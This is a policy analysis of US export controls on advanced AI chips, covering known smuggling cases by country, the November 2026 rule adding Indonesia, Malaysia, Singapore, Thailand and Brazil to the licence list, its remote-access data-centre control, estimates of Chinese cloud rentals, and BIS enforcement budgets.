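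The ranking of countries by value depends on where the South-East Asian company in the Supermicro case was based, which American prosecutors did not say in their announcement. The company bought $2.5 billion of servers, more than twice the known value of all the other cases except Megaspeed, so its location could put Malaysia, Thailand or some other country at the top of the list. In April 2026 Singapore's home affairs minister said that the United States had not approached his government to share information about Singaporean involvement in the case (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026), but this doesn't settle whether there was any.

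### Where investigators look

Counts like these would be a fair guide to smuggling routes only if diversions were equally likely to be detected in every country. The table lists six cases in Malaysia and one in Indonesia. Malaysia could have six times as many diversions, or the two countries could have the same number, with investigators six times as likely to detect one in Malaysia. The detection rate is as uncertain for each country as it is for the whole trade, so the table is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

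Detection probably varies a great deal between countries. Malaysia introduced permits in 2025 that gave its customs officers clear grounds to seize servers shipped without one. A country with no such rule might report no seizures even if many chips passed through its airports. Malaysian officials also link five attempts to one syndicate. Counting each attempt separately would make Malaysia look worse, but the higher count would partly reflect officers following up on earlier discoveries.

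Singapore was already under scrutiny over DeepSeek when its police investigation began in February 2025. American lawmakers had singled it out in a letter the month before. Singapore's government says it acted on the anonymous tip and not at another country's request. Even so, a tip about servers was more likely to be taken seriously then than a year earlier, or in a country that wasn't under scrutiny.

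American prosecutors mostly find cases with a link to the United States. All five of their cases in the table involve a person or company there, which gives them someone to arrest and records to subpoena. They would have much more trouble reaching a broker in Jakarta who bought Taiwanese-built servers from a dealer in Dubai. The five American first sales therefore don't show that half of all smuggled chips start out in the United States.

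Reporters can also miss cases. Bloomberg could trace the Indian shipments because companies sell databases of detailed Indian trade records. Reporters would find much less about a similar export from a country whose customs service keeps such records closed.

Countries missing from the table may also be smuggling routes. David Rybicki, an export-control lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, described Turkey and the United Arab Emirates as typical stops for controlled technology on its way to Russia or China. Neither country appears in the ten cases, and nor does South Korea. But in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for sending $126 million of machines to China through a Korean subsidiary. The machines were not AI chips, but the case shows that controlled goods can reach China through a close US ally.

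The cases are also old by the time they become public. Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly began working together in May 2023, almost three years before their arrests. Rybicki expects current investigations to take several more years to produce charges. Much of the alleged conduct in the table dates from 2023 to 2025, before Malaysia's permits or the November 2026 licensing rule could have pushed smugglers elsewhere. An agency that sends inspectors to the places where past cases clustered could therefore arrive after smugglers have changed routes.

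Random checks would give a fairer comparison between countries. Suppose inspectors picked 200 recorded servers at random in each of two countries and could not account for ten in the first and two in the second. Looking harder in the first country would not explain the difference. None of the official accounts describes a case that began with a random check.

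## Which countries need a US licence, and why were five added in November 2026?

Without random checks to compare countries, BIS has had to find other ways to decide which ones need a licence. It began with China, then used country groups it had drawn up for other purposes, then tried to sort the whole world into tiers. In November 2026 it added five countries by name.

### From China to the whole world

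The October 2022 rule covered only China, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about the Chinese armed forces. BIS added Macau in January 2023, but a Chinese company could still buy the same chips for a subsidiary in most other countries. In October 2023 BIS closed part of that gap by extending the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This added more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

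These groups were convenient, but BIS had not designed them with chip smuggling in mind. The Emirates, for example, are in D:4 because of concerns about missile technology. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil were in none of the three groups, and Singapore was in A:6, one of the groups of favoured partners. By the end of 2023 a data-centre company in Dubai therefore needed a licence for H100s but a similar company in Johor did not, although BIS's concern about Chinese firms using foreign data centres applied to both places. The headquarters rule covered a Chinese company's own branch in Johor. It was much less effective against a local company secretly buying for a Chinese one, because it applied only if the seller knew about the arrangement.

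In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for AI chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some buyers and places. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

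Buyers in 18 allied and partner countries, such as Japan, Taiwan and Britain, would have faced few limits. BIS would have gone on refusing nearly all applications for the D:5 countries and Macau. All other countries would have had a national cap, including the five that BIS singled out in 2026, but also India, Poland and Switzerland. The cap was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives

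790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per company did not count towards the cap, and BIS could give approved data-centre operators separate allowances. An approved American cloud company could have placed up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country.

A cap limits the damage from smuggling without anyone having to detect it. If every capped chip in a country had gone on to China, the loss would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years. But the same cap would have applied to a country with no smuggling problem. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, or roughly 130,000 chips at $50,000 each. That is more than two and a half times the three-year cap, although purchases by approved operators would not have counted towards it, and some buyers were stocking up because they expected the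 rule.

### From tiers to individual deals

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster.

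After the decision, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months while BIS promised not to apply it. Exporters could not be sure which parts of the earlier rules still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes one such doubt, over whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. BIS did not settle the question until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that they did.

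In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand because of suspected smuggling to China. Ten days later Malaysia announced its own permit system for American AI chips, and BIS did not issue the drafted rule. In early 2026 news reports described another draft, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but the administration withdrew it.

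In the Gulf, the US government negotiated with governments and approved large sales to named companies. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, each company could buy the equivalent of up to about 80,000 H100s, well above the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap for a whole country. Both companies had to meet security and reporting conditions.

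Even sales to China became possible in some cases. After the H20 approvals of August 2025, President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations in January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level. The rule required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that production for China would not take factory capacity away from them, and that the recipient had adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, and sales to China could not exceed half of a product's sales to American customers.

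By the middle of 2026, an Emirati company needed US approval for its chips, a Chinese company could apply for an H200, and a Malaysian company could import Nvidia's best Blackwell chips without BIS approval. Blackwell chips were still off limits to China, so smugglers had a reason to buy them in Malaysia.

### What changed on 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and returned to a list of named countries. It restored the requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also created a worldwide control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

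The licence requirement for the five countries covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A Malaysian company can no longer sell second-hand AI servers to another Malaysian company without a licence. The requirement also covers chips made in Taiwan, because BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. BIS also kept an exception from the Diffusion Rule for chips that go to manufacturers, which could matter to the server factories in Malaysia and Thailand.

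BIS does not require a licence for the five added countries if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, not on who sells them. According to Morrison Foerster, the company making the shipment must report it, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly.

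In the earlier example, a Singaporean distributor buys servers from Taiwan and sells them to an Australian cloud company in Malaysia. Both shipments now need a licence. If an American cloud company ordered the same servers from Taiwan for the same building in Malaysia, the shipper would only have to send BIS a report. The reports should still help BIS, which has had no regular record of shipments between two foreign countries.

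The exclusion probably covers a large part of the lawful trade, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. BIS can also compel American companies to hand over records more easily than foreign ones. But Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions, which prosecutors say were used to smuggle chips, were both American companies. A similar company could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Thailand and would need only to file a report, whereas a Thai company would need a licence. The report would help only if BIS checked whether the data centre existed.

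How much the new requirement restricts other buyers depends on how BIS reviews their applications. A presumption of approval, which BIS applied to most D:1 and D:4 countries from 2023, mainly adds delay and paperwork. Case-by-case review gives officials more room to refuse or add conditions. In the rule's introduction, BIS promises case-by-case review for the data-centre control but gives no review standard for the five countries' requirement, so buyers there will know more once BIS decides the first applications.

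A country's place on the list also affects its chip designers. Factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a customer's design is a controlled AI chip unless they can show that it isn't. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. As worded, the rule could make it harder for a Singaporean start-up to have an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip isn't for AI and the start-up never buys an Nvidia processor.

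The commerce secretary may add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. The administration had objected to the Diffusion Rule partly because it lowered countries' status as a general policy, but it now threatens to do so as a penalty.

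### How well do the reasons fit the five countries?

In the summary of the rule, BIS says it added all five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable", which is a different test. A higher-than-normal risk implies a comparison with other countries, but BIS gives no figure for the normal risk. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on how much diversion Washington will tolerate, so a country with an average rate of smuggling and very large imports could meet that test.

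The table compares the five with three places that BIS did not add. The case counts refer to the ten known cases described earlier.

| Country | Added in November 2026? | Known cases | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes | 6 | $3.2bn gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records, 2024–25 |
| Singapore | Yes | 3 | 18% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue by invoice, but under 2% by Nvidia's own deliveries |
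| Thailand | Yes | 3, two of them only on paper | Named in the reported 2025 draft |
| Indonesia | Yes | 1 | Traders' accounts of shipments to Hong Kong |
| Brazil | Yes | 0 | Planned data centre for a Chinese company |
| Taiwan | No | 3, one of them only on paper | Source of most AI chips |
| India | No | 1 | Shipments to China found in trade records |
| Japan | No | 1 | Traders' accounts of shipments to Hong Kong |

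Nine of the ten cases involve at least one of the five countries, and the tenth, the Supermicro case, involves a South-East Asian country that prosecutors have not named. This match is weaker support for the list than it looks, because officials in Washington knew about most of these cases when they chose the countries, and a list drawn up from past cases will match them.

The evidence is strongest for Malaysia, where court cases, seizures and customs data agree. The evidence for Singapore is more about companies that buy and invoice there than about chips that stay there. A licence requirement suits that problem fairly well, because BIS can ask a Singaporean distributor to name the final user before the servers leave Taiwan. There is less evidence for Thailand, but two groups of alleged smugglers thought a Thai customer would look believable in the paperwork. They would now have to apply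 for a licence to supply that customer. Indonesia appears only in the Taiwanese case, as the main alleged route.

Trade volume cannot have been the main test, because the list leaves out both Mexico, a leading exporter of AI servers, and Taiwan, where nearly all AI chips start out. Requiring a licence for Taiwan would mean BIS had to review almost every sale Nvidia makes, which is probably reason enough to leave it out. Officials may also have thought that Taiwanese prosecutors, who had charged nine people in August, were already dealing with the problem.

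Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates come up often in discussions of smuggling, but BIS did not need to name them among the five because it had already put their country groups under licence in 2023. India's omission is harder to explain. India is in A:5, the other group of favoured partners, yet it appears in the alleged shipments of Dell servers to Russia and in the trade records that C4ADS searched. If one known case is enough for Indonesia, India seems to qualify too. BIS could answer that it can add India at any time, or that it has information it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot test the second answer.

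### Brazil

The published evidence is weakest for Brazil. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points out that BIS groups Brazil with four South-East Asian hubs without explaining why. None of the ten known cases involves Brazil. Nvidia's regional chief denied in June 2026 that smugglers were using Latin America, so someone had raised the possibility months before the rule, but a suspicion that was denied is weak evidence of smuggling.

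According to The Brazilian Report, the most likely explanation is a project at Pecém, a port in the north-eastern state of Ceará. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, plans to use a very large data centre that Brazilian companies are helping to develop there. This is a reasonable guess, and the details of the November rule make it somewhat more plausible.

If ByteDance bought AI chips for Pecém itself, the seller would need a licence under the headquarters rule, which has applied since 2023. If a Brazilian company owned the chips and rented them to ByteDance, the new data-centre control would normally apply. But BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from that control, and TikTok's feed recommends videos, so a Brazilian-owned data centre that ran the feed might have escaped both controls. Adding Brazil to the list closes that gap because the Brazilian owner now needs a licence for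 the chips whatever its tenant does with them.

If this was the motive, "diversion" describes it poorly, because a server that stays in Ceará and does work BIS has chosen to exempt has not gone to a forbidden country, user or use. BIS might still worry that ByteDance would train advanced models on the machines once they were in place, or that the Brazilian owner would quietly hand them over. Either would be a real breach, and a licence could include conditions against it. But these are risks of one project, and BIS could have addressed them without requiring licences for sales to every non-American buyer in Brazil.

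Another possibility is that Washington was reacting to the wider Chinese presence in Brazil's computing market. In the same month that C-Level Folha published *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026), the site also ran an article about Chinese AI gaining ground in Brazil with cloud prices 40% lower and government contracts. On this explanation, American officials would have added Brazil because they expected trouble there, rather than because they had found it. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

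### Why November?

The administration had been considering a version of this rule since at least the 2025 draft on Malaysia and Thailand. C-Level Folha reports that the plan gained momentum after the revelations about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. The announcement came days before a meeting between President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, where chip controls were expected to come up. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was facing growing criticism for his handling of exports to China, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

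None of this shows that the five countries were a poor choice. Malaysia and Thailand had been candidates for more than a year. The timing may instead help explain why the rule came out in such a hurry, and perhaps why the published reasons are so brief.

The rule's authorship was also unusual. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, ordered and wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, but there is a practical difficulty for exporters, who must send their questions to two officials at an agency that has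 publicly said it did not write the rule.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment. The lack of prior consultation is not a very strong objection, because BIS used the same form in 2022, in 2023 and for the Diffusion Rule. Advance notice would also have given smugglers time to stock up, as lawful buyers did in early 2025.

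The short notice is a better ground for complaint. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare for most of its requirements, while the November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. Some shipments already on the way have a 30-day grace period, subject to conditions. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, only some of the affected companies get the 90 days mentioned in much of the coverage. That period is for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies.

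### The first effects

Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand after the rule came out. If the halt included American buyers, it went further than BIS required. That would not be surprising, because Nvidia would have to establish each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, set up the monthly reports, and decide what to do about distributors who had not yet found a final buyer. Delaying a sale would also cost it less than making an unlawful one, and Megaspeed had just caused it a great deal of trouble.

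Nvidia will probably lose little direct revenue at first, because it sells little directly to companies based in the region and American cloud companies can keep buying for their data centres there. Local data-centre companies have much more at stake. One that had borrowed $400 million at 8% interest to buy 1,000 servers with eight chips each would pay about $2.7 million in interest for every month of waiting. If the servers had already arrived in a warehouse but could not legally change hands, they would also lose value, adding another $6.7 million a month when written off evenly over five years.

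Financing for some data centres in the region has reportedly stalled too. Delay is one likely cause, since lenders will not want to fund a building that may have no chips. Another difficulty is the control on in-country transfers. Lenders often accept servers as security for a loan, expecting to sell them if the borrower cannot pay. In the five countries, such a sale now needs a licence unless the new owner is American, even if the original purchase was licensed. This makes the servers worth less as security.

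These burdens fall on companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing, including firms from close American allies. A Japanese or Australian company can buy the same chips at home without this licence but needs one for its data centre in Singapore, while an American competitor there does not. The reported 2025 draft would have given companies from friendly countries some temporary relief. In the rule's defence, a licence requirement is not a ban, and customers in Malaysia or Thailand can still rent capacity from American-owned data centres. Renting may be enough for a bank in Bangkok that needs computing power, but it does not help a Thai company that wants to own a data centre, and it may lead governments in the region to conclude that the rule is designed to favour American cloud companies.

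The governments' first public responses were cautious. Singapore's digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement on 17 November that they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws. Singaporean officials were also discussing the details with Washington. President Lula's government in Brazil was assessing the effects, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026), which adds that the rule covers chips designed by American companies even when they are made elsewhere.

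Malaysia had the most reason to feel badly treated, because it had already introduced permits and begun seizing shipments. A year before the rule, Cotton had suggested helping the country instead of restricting it. In a letter, he asked the Commerce Department to advise Malaysian officials on screening foreign investors and identifying the real owners of new data-centre companies, and to consider faster customs clearance for chips with built-in protections against diversion. He argued that less smuggling would mean more business for American companies in the region.

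BIS could still combine the two approaches by quickly approving applications for buyers whose ownership Malaysia has checked. But Malaysian officials had tightened their controls partly to keep the country's access to American chips. If Malaysian companies now wait months for licences anyway, the next government that Washington asks for help may doubt that it would get anything in return.

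## What does location mean when chips can be rented from abroad?

Many Malaysian buyers now need a licence that governs who may receive a chip in Malaysia. A company in Beijing that rents the same chip over a network receives no goods, and for years US export law did not restrict such rentals.

### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS took an export to mean sending hardware, software or code abroad. Under this reading, a company could let foreigners use a program on its own server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

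Renting a chip gives an AI developer most of the benefits of owning one, because the finished model is a file the developer can download. Renting became more valuable in 2023, when BIS began to require a licence for sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad. A Malaysian company could still buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to those branches. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, stresses that such arrangements were open and legal. Many of the contracts run for five to seven years.

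Chinese firms probably had reasons besides the controls to go abroad. Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that a Johor data centre with ByteDance as its main tenant opened in October 2022. The US introduced its first controls that same month, so the developer must have planned the building earlier. ByteDance also has hundreds of millions of users outside China to serve.

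ByteDance's later project with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, shows how a large rental works. Under a plan the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, Aolani would install 500 racks in Malaysia, each with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a total of 36,000 chips, or about 83,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the cost at about $2.5 billion. Aolani would buy the racks from Aivres, a server builder, and own and run them, while ByteDance would use the computing power.

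Aolani was small for such an order. It told the Journal that it was operating about $100 million of hardware, which the plan would have multiplied by 26. Investors set up the company in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and it had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Tom's Hardware could not establish who was paying for the expansion.

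Neither Nvidia nor Aolani saw a breach. Nvidia said "the export rules allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", and Aolani said its customers did not own the chips or have any claim on them. Ownership was the important point under the rules at the time, because delivering the racks would have required a licence if ByteDance had secretly owned them.

### How much computing power do Chinese firms rent?

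Press reports describe several other large deals. Huxiu relays a Financial Times report on one involving Tencent, a Chinese internet company, and the American cloud company Oracle. Two more appear in work by Carnegie and in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which also relays Financial Times reporting.

| Chinese customer | Provider | Where the chips are | Reported size |
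|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwell chips (planned) |
| Tencent | Oracle | Several South-East Asian data centres | About 100,000 chips; $7bn over five years |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | Japan | 15,000 Blackwell chips; $1.2bn |
| Tencent | Nscale, a British company | Indonesia | 6,000 Blackwell chips |

The Oracle lease works out to $70,000 per chip over five years, about what Aolani's racks would cost per chip to buy. The comparison is rough because the two deals may involve different chip models, but it suggests that a tenant on a long lease can pay for most of a machine's useful life without owning it.

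The four deals cover 157,000 chips in total. These are equivalent to about 230,000 to 360,000 H100s, depending on whether Oracle's chips are as powerful as H100s or Blackwells.

ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation in early 2026 to estimate the worldwide total. It assigned a range of sizes to each known overseas cluster that serves Chinese companies. The cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty. The simulation added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and press reports, then scaled up the total to account for undiscovered rentals. The median estimate was 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

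At the median estimate, rented chips would supply about 36% of all the computing power available to Chinese companies, more than twice as much as ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggled chips. The multiplier is the weakest part of the method because it represents the rentals for which there is no evidence. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would say.

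King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets wider limits on how much compute Chinese firms rent. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which leaves 16 million, and then the capacity that American AI developers use, which leaves 11 million. A closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers reduces this to about 9 million. Chinese firms could have reached that limit only by renting everything on the rental market that American developers had not taken.

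King added up reported Chinese rentals to get a lower limit of 670,000, and thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 50% higher, a modest difference given how little either could observe. However, both rely on reported deals, so their agreement does not rule out a large amount of unreported renting.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also forecast remote access of about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. China's total would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same period, so rentals would supply 43% of the growth. The institute made this forecast before the November rule and used it to argue for tighter limits.

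Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This figure covers more than AI computing, because the capacity also runs online shops, games and video services, many of which need no AI chips. Huxiu similarly points out that one cannot simply infer the number of GPUs Alibaba has overseas from its data centres there.

Nvidia itself reportedly limits Chinese customers to 49% of a cloud partner's business. If Nvidia applied that limit to Aolani and measured it by the value of hardware, Aolani would need about $2.6 billion of machines for other customers before it could devote $2.5 billion to ByteDance. Such a limit keeps partners from depending entirely on Chinese customers, but it does not cap how much Chinese firms can rent in total, since they can rent from any number of partners.

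Researchers also disagree about whether Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is not very convincing, because the exchanges that must be fast during training are between chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report. Chinese limits on sending personal data out of the country may be a greater obstacle for some projects. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai, found that the most advanced Chinese models still depended largely on Blackwell-class hardware reached through partners abroad.

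### The data-centre provision of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had started asking about remote users before it restricted them. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China required licence applicants to list any remote users who were in China or seven other countries, or whose ultimate parent was based there. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips overseas.

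The November rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a head office or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The section does not make renting itself an export. BIS already applied the same head office and parent test to buyers, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese whether it buys chips or rents computing power.

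"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by refusing to ask obvious questions. A supplier that makes reasonable inquiries but is told a convincing lie is in a much better position.

The threshold for significant computing power is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. It takes fewer current chips to reach it. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic power and so a TPP of about 36,300:

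12,000,000 ÷ 36,300 ≈ 330 chips

Four of the 72-chip racks in Aolani's plan would fall just below the threshold of about 330 chips, and a fifth would put the total above it. At the plan's price per chip, 330 chips cost about $23 million. The full 500 racks would hold about 109 times the threshold.

A provider cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Two linked halls with 500 H100s each would be under the limit separately, but their combined TPP of 15.8 million would exceed it.

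The control still applies after chips are delivered. If a Malaysian company buys servers for a local bank and later rents them to Tencent above the threshold, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if the company holding the servers had no part in the original sale. Suppliers also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American parts.

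Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays an account from three unnamed people that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad in the days before the rule. This may have gained them little, because a reservation for future capacity may not count as an existing service.

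### Does the provision close the gap?

BIS says that the rule treats remote access more like physical shipments, and this is true for large, openly Chinese customers. The control applies worldwide, so it covers Tencent's chips in both Japan and Malaysia, and moving to a country off the licensing list would not avoid it. The exclusion for American buyers applies only to the separate five-country requirement, so Oracle would need a licence for new chips in Malaysia if it knew that they would serve Tencent above the threshold.

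The threat of future restrictions also gives BIS influence over chips that arrived years ago. A cloud company that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips has good reason to comply, but one that has finished buying has less reason to, especially if complying would mean breaking a seven-year contract with a Chinese tenant.

The export control may not cover data centres in the United States. An American company that installs chips in a Virginia data centre makes no export, reexport or in-country transfer as BIS defines them, so there may be no transaction to license. ChinaTalk's estimate includes some Chinese use of American data centres. US authorities should at least be able to investigate these rentals more easily than rentals in Johor.

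The threshold leaves a second gap because TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, not how long a customer uses them. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million hours of H800 time. A provider with 750 H100s, just under the limit, could supply that many chip-hours in about five months. A customer could also rent 750 from each of ten unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but well for inference, or answering users' questions. The provision is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than to limiting inference.

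Several of the rule's terms are still unclear. An operator has to judge whether a backup connection between two sites counts as linking them, and whether to separate its Chinese customers from the others. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and the method of adding sites together in their public comments. It also calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS now treats some past deployments as breaches, providers that relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions will have a strong complaint. Wiley, another law firm, reads the rule as narrowing those opinions without fully overturning them.

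Verification is even harder, because an inspector counting racks cannot see who is logged in. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore with a local director, and the provider would see only a Singaporean customer paying its bills. Even an honest provider may have trouble proving what its chips are used for. ByteDance could lawfully use a large cluster for TikTok's recommendations, which BIS exempts. If it also trained a language model on those machines, the workload records might be the only evidence. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to be required to identify their customers, as banks are. King notes that providers do not appear to share figures on Chinese use with the US government.

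Another objection is that the rule will push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Huxiu cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Huawei would take more than half of China's AI chip market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8%. Losing access to rented Blackwells would give Tencent and ByteDance more reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and some companies might never return to Nvidia.

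In the short term, Chinese developers cannot replace what they would lose. Developers told Asia Society that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind, and Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. ServerNews, citing Epoch AI, says the main obstacle to making more is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. As long as that shortage lasts, extra orders will lengthen Huawei's waiting list more than they raise its output. The objection applies more to the next five years than to 2027, and it will become stronger if Chinese memory production catches up.

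### Reading sales data when the user is elsewhere

If Aolani's project went ahead as planned, Nvidia's accounts, Malaysian customs records and a register of owners would all omit ByteDance, for which the cluster was built, just as they would omit Alibaba in Megaspeed's case. National totals have the same problem. If all the computing power in ChinaTalk's rental estimate were outside the United States and China, Chinese companies would be using a median of 28% of the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents there, with a range of 17% to 50%. The true share is lower if they rent some of that computing power from data centres in the United States.

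About 10% of the world's AI computing power is in China, but adding ChinaTalk's median estimate of what Chinese companies rent abroad raises China's share to about 15%. A map of chip sales therefore understates Chinese use and overstates how much computing power Malaysian, Indonesian and Japanese companies have for themselves. Large imports into Malaysia could reflect local demand, lawful rental to ByteDance or onward shipment to Shenzhen, and the customs entry for a server would look the same in each case.

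## Who enforces the rules, and with what resources?

Someone has to visit the building, read the contracts and question the owner to find out whether servers in Malaysia are being used by a local bank, a Chinese tenant or a smuggler. US law gives that job mainly to BIS, but its agents have police powers only inside the United States. Abroad, BIS relies on a few officers at American embassies and on foreign governments, which enforce their own laws.

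### BIS's money and staff

CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion article, contrasts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case with the $122 million it says Washington spent on policing export controls in 2025. *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), testimony to a House committee by BIS head Kessler, gives $122 million as the budget of BIS's enforcement unit for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). That budget covers enforcement of every export rule BIS administers, and Kessler did not say how much goes to enforcing the chip rules. It does not cover the FBI or the Justice Department's prosecutors, who work on many of the same cases.

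| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235m | $450m |
| Enforcement unit | $122m | $301m |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

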